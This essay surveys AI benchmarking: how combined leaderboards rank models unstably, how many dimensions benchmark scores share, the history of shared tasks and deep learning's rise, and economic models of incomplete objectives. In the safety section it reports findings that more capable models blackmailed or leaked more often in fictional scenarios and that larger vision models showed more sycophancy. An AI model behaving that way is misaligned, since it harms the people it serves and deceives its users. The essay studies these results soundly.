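
### Varied tasks and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that trouble is possible without giving its size. Zhang and Hardt therefore defined two quantities that they could measure on real benchmarks. Diversity is the amount of disagreement between tasks about the order of the models. For n tasks and m models, it is

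W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m)).

Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all the tasks and the average total. W is 0 when every task gives the same order, which puts the totals as far apart as possible, and 1 when the orders cancel out and all the totals are equal.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that someone could cause without changing the order of the existing models on any task. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the reference answers in chosen tasks with random ones. This moves every model's expected score on a task towards chance by the same proportion, so the order on that task should stay the same, but the task counts for less in the average. In effect, they measured how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each task. For benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of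 the models and searched for other models whose addition would change their order most.

More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed order, and at 0.77 with the largest change in any one model's rank. Across eleven that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The plots also include artificial benchmarks, such as one with random scores, which may have raised these correlations. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its model pairs changed order in the worst case. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs changed order in the worst case.

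This trade-off is partly arithmetic. If every task puts A above B, no set of positive weights can put B above A, so a benchmark whose tasks agree has to be stable. The sensitivity figures are also worst cases, since the search could randomise 99% or more of a task's answers, which amounts to weighting the tasks far more unevenly than anyone would on purpose. But smaller changes can still matter. Rofin and colleagues changed the winner on SuperGLUE, one of the less diverse benchmarks, by switching to other reasonable voting rules.

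Accuracy, safety and cost are all worth including in a leaderboard because they differ. But the more they differ, the more the ranking depends on how its designers combined them.

### When majority rankings work

Gordienko and colleagues reply that one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, universal domain, is too strict. It requires a rule to work for every possible combination of orders, but real metrics follow patterns. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate and slower. If metrics only produce certain combinations, a rule that works for those is good enough.

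One such pattern is single-peakedness. A set of metrics is single-peaked if someone can place the models along a line so that, for each metric, the results get steadily worse in both directions from the best model. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed best at one end and accuracy best at the other. On the subject Human Aging, three metrics produced these orders:

| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
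|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (1106) | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 (1106) |
| Length | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (1106) |

Each metric has a different winner, but the metrics are single-peaked when the models are placed on a line with GPT-4 (0613) in the middle. That model beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 (1106) by the same margin, so the majority ranking is consistent. Three models can be ordered this way exactly when at least one of them is not the worst on any metric, which is true of GPT-4 (0613) here. In the Formal Logic example, each model was worst on one metric, so they can't be ordered this way.

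Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority always produces a consistent ranking when the number of metrics is odd and all of them are single-peaked along the same ordering of models. The method then meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain, and the model at the middle peak wins. On Human Aging, the peaks are in the order accuracy, length, time, so the model at the length peak wins.

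To find out how common such patterns are, Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics on all 57 subjects. Majority rankings were consistent in 93.65% of these 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% when they substituted random orders. This is good evidence that the metrics have a helpful structure. However, four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differed mainly in how strictly they treated extra text and formatting. The results look quite different once they are split by the kind of metric:

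| Three metrics used | Single-peaked | Majority ranking consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two versions of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

When all three metrics measure accuracy, they hardly disagree. When two do, they nearly always agree and outvote the third, so the ranking is consistent because it is more or less an accuracy ranking. Only the last row combines objectives that compete, and about one case in five there has no consistent order. Three random orders of three models have no consistent order about one time in 18, though that share rises as more models are added.

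Single-peakedness guarantees a consistent ranking, but a ranking can be consistent without it, which is why the last column is higher. Results were less favourable outside language models. On OpenML, a machine-learning collection, majority rankings were consistent on 40 of 80 datasets. Even a consistent ranking gives every metric one vote, so whoever chooses the metrics also chooses their weights.

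### How many dimensions benchmark results have

The choice of rule would matter much less if most benchmarks ranked models in nearly the same order. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These correlations are partly due to models improving over time. If a table includes models from 2019 and 2025, the recent ones will score higher on almost any test, so the tests' rankings will look similar.

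The usual way to count the dimensions in such results is principal component analysis. It starts from a table of models and benchmarks, usually after putting the benchmarks on a common scale. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most across the models. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If every pair of N benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r is positive, the first component's share of the total variance is

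(1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance. With two uncorrelated benchmarks, it still explains 50%, so a large share is less impressive when the table has few benchmarks.

Recent studies agree that the first dimension explains a large share of the variance in benchmark scores, but their estimates differ. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes to it about half the variance in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75%, using a related method, factor analysis, on 156 models and ten benchmarks. Earlier findings also differed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models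 that separated language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, and a 2024 study in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports the highest figures, using 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In blocks of the table with no missing scores, the first component accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance, and the first two together accounted for more than 90%. But the blocks are small. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ along at most five dimensions, so it is not very surprising that two dimensions cover most of the variation.

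In a better test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and tried to recover them from the others. The error was lowest with two dimensions. Since more than three-quarters of their table is empty, this could mean either that there are only two dimensions or that there are too few scores to estimate a third.

The number of components needed also depends on how varied the benchmarks are. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) needed two components to explain 90% of the variance among 5,452 models on the subjects of MMLU, which are all multiple-choice knowledge tests. He needed eight for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards.

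*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A structure with a single general factor predicted answers the researchers had held back with an AUC of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks raised the AUC to 0.95. The researchers concluded that the general factor is real but that one dimension is not enough. Many of the models were variants of the same few originals, so the result may not carry over to leading commercial models.

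### What the smaller dimensions contain

Epoch AI's second component was only just distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights on tests where a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

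Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found several Claude models near one end of their second component and competition mathematics at the other. However, their component put agentic web search on the same side as mathematics, whereas Epoch's put agent tasks on the opposite side. These data probably have a second dimension, but what it represents is uncertain. One explanation Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention is that it partly reflects how much each model's training covered the kind of task in the benchmark.

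Hardy and colleagues found a possible conflict between two abilities. Instruction-tuned models did much better on the factor specific to following instructions, but worse on the one specific to MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. The gain was very consistent across repeated estimates, while the loss was much less so.

A dimension can be small across all models and still matter a great deal to someone choosing between the best ones. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a separate skill. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points and each separate skill has one of 5, the correlation between the tests is

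20² / (20² + 5²) = 0.94.

Among the leading models, general ability might vary by only 3 points. If the separate skills vary as before, the correlation is

3² / (3² + 5²) = 0.26.

Nothing about the tests has changed. The comparison has just left out the weak models, which were the main reason for the high correlation.

On real leaderboards, too, the overall order is more reliable than the order at the top. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's two-dimensional method recovers a hidden score with a median error of 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to separate the top two models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which were one point apart in October. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their models by the general factor, the overall order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the top 1% remained in it.

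### Safety, honesty and cost

Most of these tables consist of capability tests, so a large first dimension does not show that safety or cost varies with it. Some safety results do seem to vary with capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, all 133 benchmarks, including one labelled Safety, were related to the first component in the same direction, but Safety's link was among the five weakest.

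Studies that look at particular kinds of unsafe behaviour find a less regular relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' propensity for unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings on Arena. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, it had these rank correlations with three other results:

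| Result | First group of models | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Success at multi-step retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More capable models were better at the retail tasks and, in the first group, more likely to blackmail or leak. This negative correlation between capability and safety shrank when the researchers added more models, though their data are compatible with no change or with a large one. The relationship seems to depend on the kind of safety and on which models are in the sample, so these results don't establish that capability makes models less safe.

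Whether one ranking can represent several objectives depends even on the metric used within a single benchmark. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge scores correlated with MMLU scores at 0.71 when they gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records, but at 0.16 when they counted only the safe records.

Safety benchmarks also disagree with each other. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a weak model can score well because it couldn't complete the task. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between the two benchmarks in their first seven models, with a correlation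 of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. Many claims about capability and safety rest on samples not much larger than seven.

Newer models also rank differently depending on the objective. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's circumstances, scored 15 models on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol led every other model on capability by at least 0.54, but on avoiding harm it scored only slightly higher than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 lower.

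There is less evidence on honesty. The SimpleQA results gave one case in which accuracy and candour diverged. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites another, a study of the Qwen2.5-VL family, which works with images. Between the versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, reliance on language shortcuts instead of the picture fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while visual sycophancy, roughly the tendency to go along with the user instead of the picture, rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. This result from one family of models is a reason to measure honesty separately, but it doesn't show that larger models are generally less honest.

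Greater capability often costs more, as Claude Opus 5.5's effort settings showed. HELM's accuracy and efficiency metrics conflicted in the same way, which is why their scores were so rarely single-peaked, meaning that the models could rarely be put in one order along which each metric's scores rose to a peak and then fell. Among Pareto-optimal models, better answers cost more, so a buyer has to decide how much the improvement is worth.

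### Correlation and importance

Even a strong correlation between two objectives would not show that they matter equally. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities. Similarly, the weights in a principal component reflect how results vary together, not how much they matter. If an analyst rescales two positively correlated benchmarks to the same spread, the first component always gives them equal weight, even if one tests coding and the other tests refusal to help poisoners.

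If every model does equally badly on a benchmark, that benchmark has no effect on the models' overall ranking, however serious the failure. *HEARSAYBENCH* comes fairly close to this case, since no model averaged more than 3.08 on avoiding harm, while the best reached 4.76 on tone. Even if capability and safety were perfectly correlated, the most capable model would be the safest available but might still not be safe enough to use.

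It also matters why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two explanations that would produce much the same benchmark results. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on each of the many abilities customers want.

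Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees somewhat stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if every ability improved together. In the contingent world, if a developer stopped working on safety, its safety scores could fall behind while its other scores kept rising, even if safety and capability had been closely correlated until then.

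## How shared scores came to organise AI research

Developers find it easier to work on an ability if they can show that they have improved it. In the 1950s, researchers who built machines to read handwriting had no agreed way to show improvement, because each laboratory tested its method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of benchmarks with Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs who asked 50 people to write out the 26 letters and ten digits. They put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards and used them to test other laboratories' methods.

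One of these methods, by Bledsoe and Browning, had a reported accuracy of 78.4%. On the new characters it got 19.6%, where random guessing among 36 characters would get about 3%. The gap does not necessarily mean that Bledsoe and Browning exaggerated. Their samples may have been easier, and Highleyman and Kamentsky tested their own reproduction of the method. Either way, accuracy on one laboratory's handwriting samples was a poor guide to accuracy on anyone else's.

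Several laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to post the data for the cost of reproduction and shipping. He warned that it was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard. Bledsoe later trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data. Without that separation, a method can score well by storing the examples it was trained on. Researchers adopted the dataset mainly because it was available and because other people who had used it could interpret a result on it.

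### A condition of funding

DARPA made shared tests a matter of policy. In the 1960s the agency had given a few leading laboratories large grants with few conditions, and it had little idea what the money was producing. According to a DARPA-commissioned history quoted in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by the speakers' body language and nervousness. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, funding for the field largely dried up until the mid-1980s.

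DARPA returned to speech recognition through the Common Task Framework. The agency chose a problem, divided it into tasks and set a numerical measure of success for each one. Researchers worked with shared data, and NIST, the standards institute, tested their systems on unseen recordings. The winner got the grant, but everyone had to explain their methods. Orr and Kang credit the framework to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, and date it to 1986. Koch and Peterson write that another manager, Allen Sears, proposed the idea in 1985 and that Wayne organised the first contest in 1987.

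DARPA first used shared tasks to protect against fraud, according to an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). Church and Hestness (2019) say in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America. Church worked in the field during those years, so this is a participant's judgement, but it fits what Koch and Peterson heard in interviews. Researchers were less keen on the tasks, and one complained that it was like being "in first grade again".

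Two teams entered the first contest. Carnegie Mellon University used hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, which works out what someone said from probabilities learned from data. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, and a year later, when five more teams took part, it beat the rule-based system decisively. The metric was the share of words a system got right, regardless of how much each word mattered to the sentence. Even so, the results settled an argument that years of debate had not. In this case, using a single score widened the field, because it gave researchers a reason to consider a method that many experts had written off.

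The framework also changed researchers' daily work. According to Orr and Kang, they began to test their systems every hour on data they had set aside. They could change one part of a system, run the test and keep the change if the score went up, without waiting for a journal's reviewers, who might take months to respond. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

Such frequent testing has a statistical cost. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and a system gets 80% of them right. The standard error of its score is

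√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percentage points. If a team tried 24 changes in a day and none had any real effect, the best of them would still appear to add about 2.5 points on average, assuming the 24 results varied independently. Versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, so luck would usually add less than this. NIST's unseen recordings gave a further check.

Shared tests soon affected what researchers could publish. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers on language processing in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Church had helped to found a series of meetings for this kind of work in 1993, when its supporters wanted only to be included. He later wrote that "there is no longer much room for anything else". Common tests don't have to have this effect. Weinstein (1994), reporting on an agency workshop, praised a "hub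 and spoke" design for speech tests that had balanced common evaluation with diverse research goals. Freiesleben and Zezulka, however, describe how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models and coordinating research.

### Winning the Netflix Prize

Companies later took over as sponsors. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental business, offered $1 million to anyone who could beat the accuracy of its recommendation system by 10%. The task was to predict how many stars a customer would give a film. Netflix released 100 million ratings from 480,189 customers. It set three million ratings aside for testing and kept one of its two test sets private so that nobody could tailor a system to it. About 40,000 teams took part, and many followed their progress on a public leaderboard.

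BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team led by researchers from AT&T, reached the target in June 2009. Its system combined 104 algorithms through a neural network. Netflix paid the prize but never used the system. Its engineers concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of putting something so complicated into production.

Netflix's business had also changed. It launched its streaming service in 2007, and by 2009 it could record what people watched, where they paused and whether they finished. Predicting what would keep someone watching had become more useful to Netflix than predicting a star rating.

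As far as anyone knows, the system at the top of the leaderboard did predict ratings best. But the ranking didn't account for engineering cost or for a change in what Netflix wanted to predict. Besides the prize, the researchers got access to data on a scale that few people outside large companies had. Netflix could work out the cost of running the system for itself, so it didn't have to follow the score. The contest is good evidence that a score can direct the work of thousands of people, but it also shows that the sponsor of a score won't always act on it.

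### Benchmarks and the rise of deep learning

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways for a science to judge its results. In "organic" evaluation, researchers review, cite and argue about each other's work, and weigh accuracy against qualities such as simplicity, explanation and cost. Agreement can take years. In "formal" evaluation, a central body picks one or a few measures and gets a clear answer quickly. They argue that benchmarking replaced much of the organic evaluation in AI research with formal evaluation. This helped to produce what they call a monoculture, in which the field concentrated on building ever-larger deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers that learn from large amounts of data.

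Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Benchmark tables later largely replaced these plots. Suppose method A gets 60% with a thousand examples and 90% with a million, while method B gets 75% and 85%. A learning curve shows that B is better when data are scarce. A benchmark table would give only the final figures, 90% and 85%, and B's developer would find it harder to explain why it matters.

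The evidence comes from 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, archives, and 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. Koch and Peterson searched the papers for keywords linked to five approaches to AI and estimated how many papers on each appeared over time. The number of papers on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank.

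The take-off followed the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in which a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten points below any competitor's. Its design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000, and its creators trained it on graphics chips. After that, the safest way to publish a record score was to start from the model that held the record and improve it slightly. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that more data and computation guarantee at least some improvement, but nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

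The paper counts are good evidence that the concentration happened, but weaker evidence of its cause. Deep learning was much more accurate on tasks that people cared about, so it might have spread under any system of evaluation. Benchmarks had also been in use for 25 years before 2012, when decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had their supporters. Koch and Peterson answer that reviewers and theorists still rewarded other qualities in that period, and that limited data and computing power kept any one approach from pulling far ahead.

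But on this answer, benchmarking is one cause among several, since the concentration also needed large datasets, graphics chips and companies with the money to use them. According to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent just over $6 billion. The interviews help explain why researchers chose safe projects, although the interviewees were describing those choices after they knew how things had turned out. Comparing branches of AI that adopted benchmarks at different times would be a stronger test of benchmarking's effect.

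A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, gives a more balanced account of the cause, describing a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded the accuracy that large deep learning models were best at, and the models' opacity then made them harder to judge in any other way. Because influence ran in both directions, the fact that benchmarks came first is weak evidence of how much of the concentration they caused. The later version also describes organic evaluation in early AI as weak, so benchmarks may have filled a gap as much as they replaced a working system.

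Researchers still judge AI systems in ways besides shared scores. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) identifies six main approaches, of which benchmarking is one, though that doesn't settle which approach has the most influence over publication and funding.

### How few datasets the field used

If benchmarks coordinate research, it matters how many there are and who makes them. Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster studied this using records from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. Koch describes the results in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). The study covered tens of thousands of papers and about 130 task communities, which are groups of researchers who work on the same problem.

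Many research communities relied on a few datasets, and this concentration had increased since 2015. Communities also tended to prefer datasets made for other tasks, even when they had created their own, though this was less common in language processing. About 12 of roughly 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use, and most of that use came from one or two datasets per institution. Koch suggests that a researcher who knows of a more suitable dataset may still have to use the famous one for a paper to be taken seriously.

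The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is best known as a measure of income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all the use goes to one dataset out of many. For example, if 100 papers use four datasets 25 times each, the coefficient is 0. If the split is 85, 5, 5 and 5, it is 0.6.

Koch describes the trend as communities using fewer and fewer datasets, but the Gini coefficient can also rise without anyone abandoning a dataset. Suppose four datasets have 25 uses each, and researchers publish four more that are used once each. The coefficient rises from 0 to 0.46, even though the original four are used as much as before. Koch says that people create datasets that then go unused, so this may be part of what happened. Whether researchers abandon old datasets or ignore new ones, most of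 their work depends on a few datasets, and grants for new datasets would help only if researchers then used them.

Koch says that the study measured the risk of distorted progress and did not test whether any distortion had occurred. The study also predates the current language models. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 60 language-model benchmarks which found that top models now routinely get close to the maximum score, after which researchers build new benchmarks. Under those conditions, researchers are less likely to depend on one dataset for a decade, even if they compete for the top score as much as ever.

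### Hardt's defence and its limits

Defenders and critics of benchmarks largely agree on how much benchmarks organise AI research. The best-known defence comes from Moritz Hardt, who accepts most of the criticism. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he grants that benchmarks encourage narrow research aims and gaming, and give large companies an advantage. But he argues that anyone who thinks AI has made real progress must also accept that benchmarks have worked in some sense, because the field advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the same institute, calls the benchmark the only mechanism that moderates what the research community does.

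Hardt finds this success puzzling. By the rules of statistics, researchers should keep a test set private and use it sparingly. Instead, they published their test sets online and competed on them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures sorted into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. With so many attempts, one would expect the leading models to owe much of their position to luck or to quirks of the data.

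A model's accuracy on one dataset often fails to carry over to another, even a similar one, as happened with Bledsoe and Browning's 78.4%. Rankings carry over far better. Popular models come in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over well to many other datasets.

In the most demanding test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy material from the web designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They trained all the key network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that the competition had found designs that were better at learning to classify images, rather than just rewarding familiarity with one set of pictures. It also partly answers the worry about concentrated datasets, because at least for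 ImageNet, a higher rank still indicated a better model on other data after years of heavy use.

The agreement between ImageNet and ImageNot does not show whether benchmarks narrowed the aims of research. Both datasets rank designs by accuracy, so the designs might rank differently on energy use or on how easily people can understand their decisions. The datasets are also the same size. In the example of methods A and B, two datasets of a million pictures would both put A first, but a hospital with a thousand scans would still be better off with B. And researchers could retrain only existing designs, so ImageNot could not have revealed whether the competition had discouraged work on a better alternative.

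There is some evidence that benchmarks held back some ideas. Lotfi and colleagues point out that support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and that most of the field moved to them. Neural methods for translation also existed by 1997 but didn't outperform other methods until the 2010s, after hardware, data and training methods had improved. The researchers worry that an idea has to survive its uncompetitive years to be useful later, which is harder if every publication venue asks for a competitive score.

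But both of these ideas survived and eventually did well on benchmarks. They are evidence of delay more than of permanent loss, though ideas that died out completely would be much harder to find. Another of their examples counts against the argument. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates samples and another tries to tell them from real data, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, at a time when Koch and Peterson think the monoculture was already forming.

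Shared scores may also cause problems for people outside AI research. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) argues that social scientists inherit language tools whose developers aimed for the highest accuracy on benchmark data. A sociologist may care whether a tool treats a text as a mixture of topics or represents its words as points in space, because the choice affects what they can learn from the results about the people who wrote the text. A computer scientist comparing accuracy may see that choice as much less important.

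Hardt doesn't extend his defence to the leaderboards that now rank language models. The reliable rankings came from single tasks on which every model had the same training data. Language models learn from enormous collections of text that outsiders cannot inspect, so some have trained much more than others on the kind of question in a benchmark. This is called training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a benchmark's kind of task in training, but not the test items themselves. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. That would make the comparison fairer, but it would not reduce the instability he and Zhang found in benchmarks that combine many different tasks.

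Lotfi and colleagues see a further difficulty with safety and interpretability. People have to decide what counts as safe behaviour before they can test for it, whereas whether a picture contains a spaniel doesn't depend on who is scoring the model. Higher ImageNet scores went with better image recognition on other data, but Lotfi and colleagues say nobody has yet established a similar link for safety.

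## Why an incomplete score shifts effort

Around 1990, supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expected it to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) used this dispute to introduce an economic model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

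In a simple version, the worker spends t₁ hours on a task that nobody can measure and t₂ hours on one that the employer can. The employer sees a result x = μ(t₂) + ε, where μ rises with the hours worked and ε is random error, and pays αx + β. The job is then worth

αμ(t₂) + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

to the worker. C is the personal cost of the hours, σ² is the variance of the error, and r is how much the worker dislikes risk. Because C depends only on total hours, moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one costs the worker nothing and raises the expected pay. If α is even slightly above zero, the worker spends no time at all on the unmeasured task.

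In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home renovation example, a homeowner can easily check whether the builder finished on time, but not how much attention went into the details. If the job is worthless without that attention, a bonus for punctuality ruins it, and the best contract is a fixed fee. The fixed fee works because they also assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it up as the customer asks.

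This extreme result comes from treating hours as perfectly interchangeable. A builder who takes pride in good joinery, or who gets bored doing only one thing, would respond less to the bonus. More generally, rewards for one task should be weaker when it competes for time with other tasks that are hard to measure. This could explain why manufacturers rarely pay by the piece, why those that do often watch quality closely, and why a magazine may pay freelancers by the word and its own reporters a salary. There are other possible explanations, though. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that homeowners often change their plans halfway through, which would make a deadline clause useless anyway.

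An employer can pay a fixed wage, but a benchmark's designer cannot remove the attention and sales that a high rank may bring. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. An AI company can do this by setting up a separate safety team. That protects the team's working hours, but the company still has to decide how many people and how much computing power the team gets.

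### Ten units of effort

Suppose an AI team has 10 units of effort to divide between coding (x) and safety (y). The true value of its model is √x + √y, so each extra unit of effort on either adds less than the one before. The leaderboard tests only coding, so the score is √x.

| Effort on coding | Effort on safety | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
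| 20 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 6.32 |

If the team moves from an even split to working only on coding, its score rises by 41% and the true value falls by 29%. This happens even though nobody has cheated and the score still measures coding perfectly.

If the team's resources then double and it spends all 20 units on coding, the value returns to 4.47, the same as with 10 units split evenly. Anyone comparing those two models would see that the score had doubled and the value had not fallen. They would see the loss only if they compared the value with the 6.32 that the team could have achieved with 20 units. AI developers' budgets have grown quickly, so the fact that each year's models are at least as useful as the previous year's is weak evidence that scores aren't distorting the work.

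The loss is much smaller if the score gives safety even a modest weight. With a score of √x + ½√y, the team would do best to put 8 units into coding and 2 into safety, for a true value of 4.24. That is 0.23 less than the even split, compared with a loss of 1.31 when the score omits safety. A modest weight may help less in practice, because the square roots make the first units of safety work by far the most valuable. If safety work only paid off after a large investment, a modest weight might achieve nothing.

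### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about AI systems that pursue an incomplete objective. People care about L attributes of the world, but the designer gives the system an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. They make these assumptions:

1. People are better off with more of any attribute, if the others stay the same.
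2. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them up, so reducing one attribute always frees resources for another.
3. Each attribute has a minimum.
4. The system keeps raising its objective until it gets as high as it can go, or without limit if there is no maximum.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it without affecting the objective, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise the objective, so the process could not have settled.

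Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each attribute. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system maximises it with about 7.07 for each and zero for the other two, which gives a total of 14.1. The loss is 29%, the same as in the equivalent problem of the team with 100 units of effort and four tasks, two of them scored. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total rose at first and then fell. Whichever two attributes they put in the objective, people ended up worse off than when they started.

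Their best-known theorem is that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. A big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or very bad for people, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The AI team doesn't meet the second condition because it cannot spend less than nothing on safety, so the value of its 10 units never drops below 3.16. In real cases, how large the loss can get depends on what people left out. The share of harmful requests that a model refuses cannot go below zero, but the damage from a model that refuses nothing depends on its capabilities and may have no clear limit.

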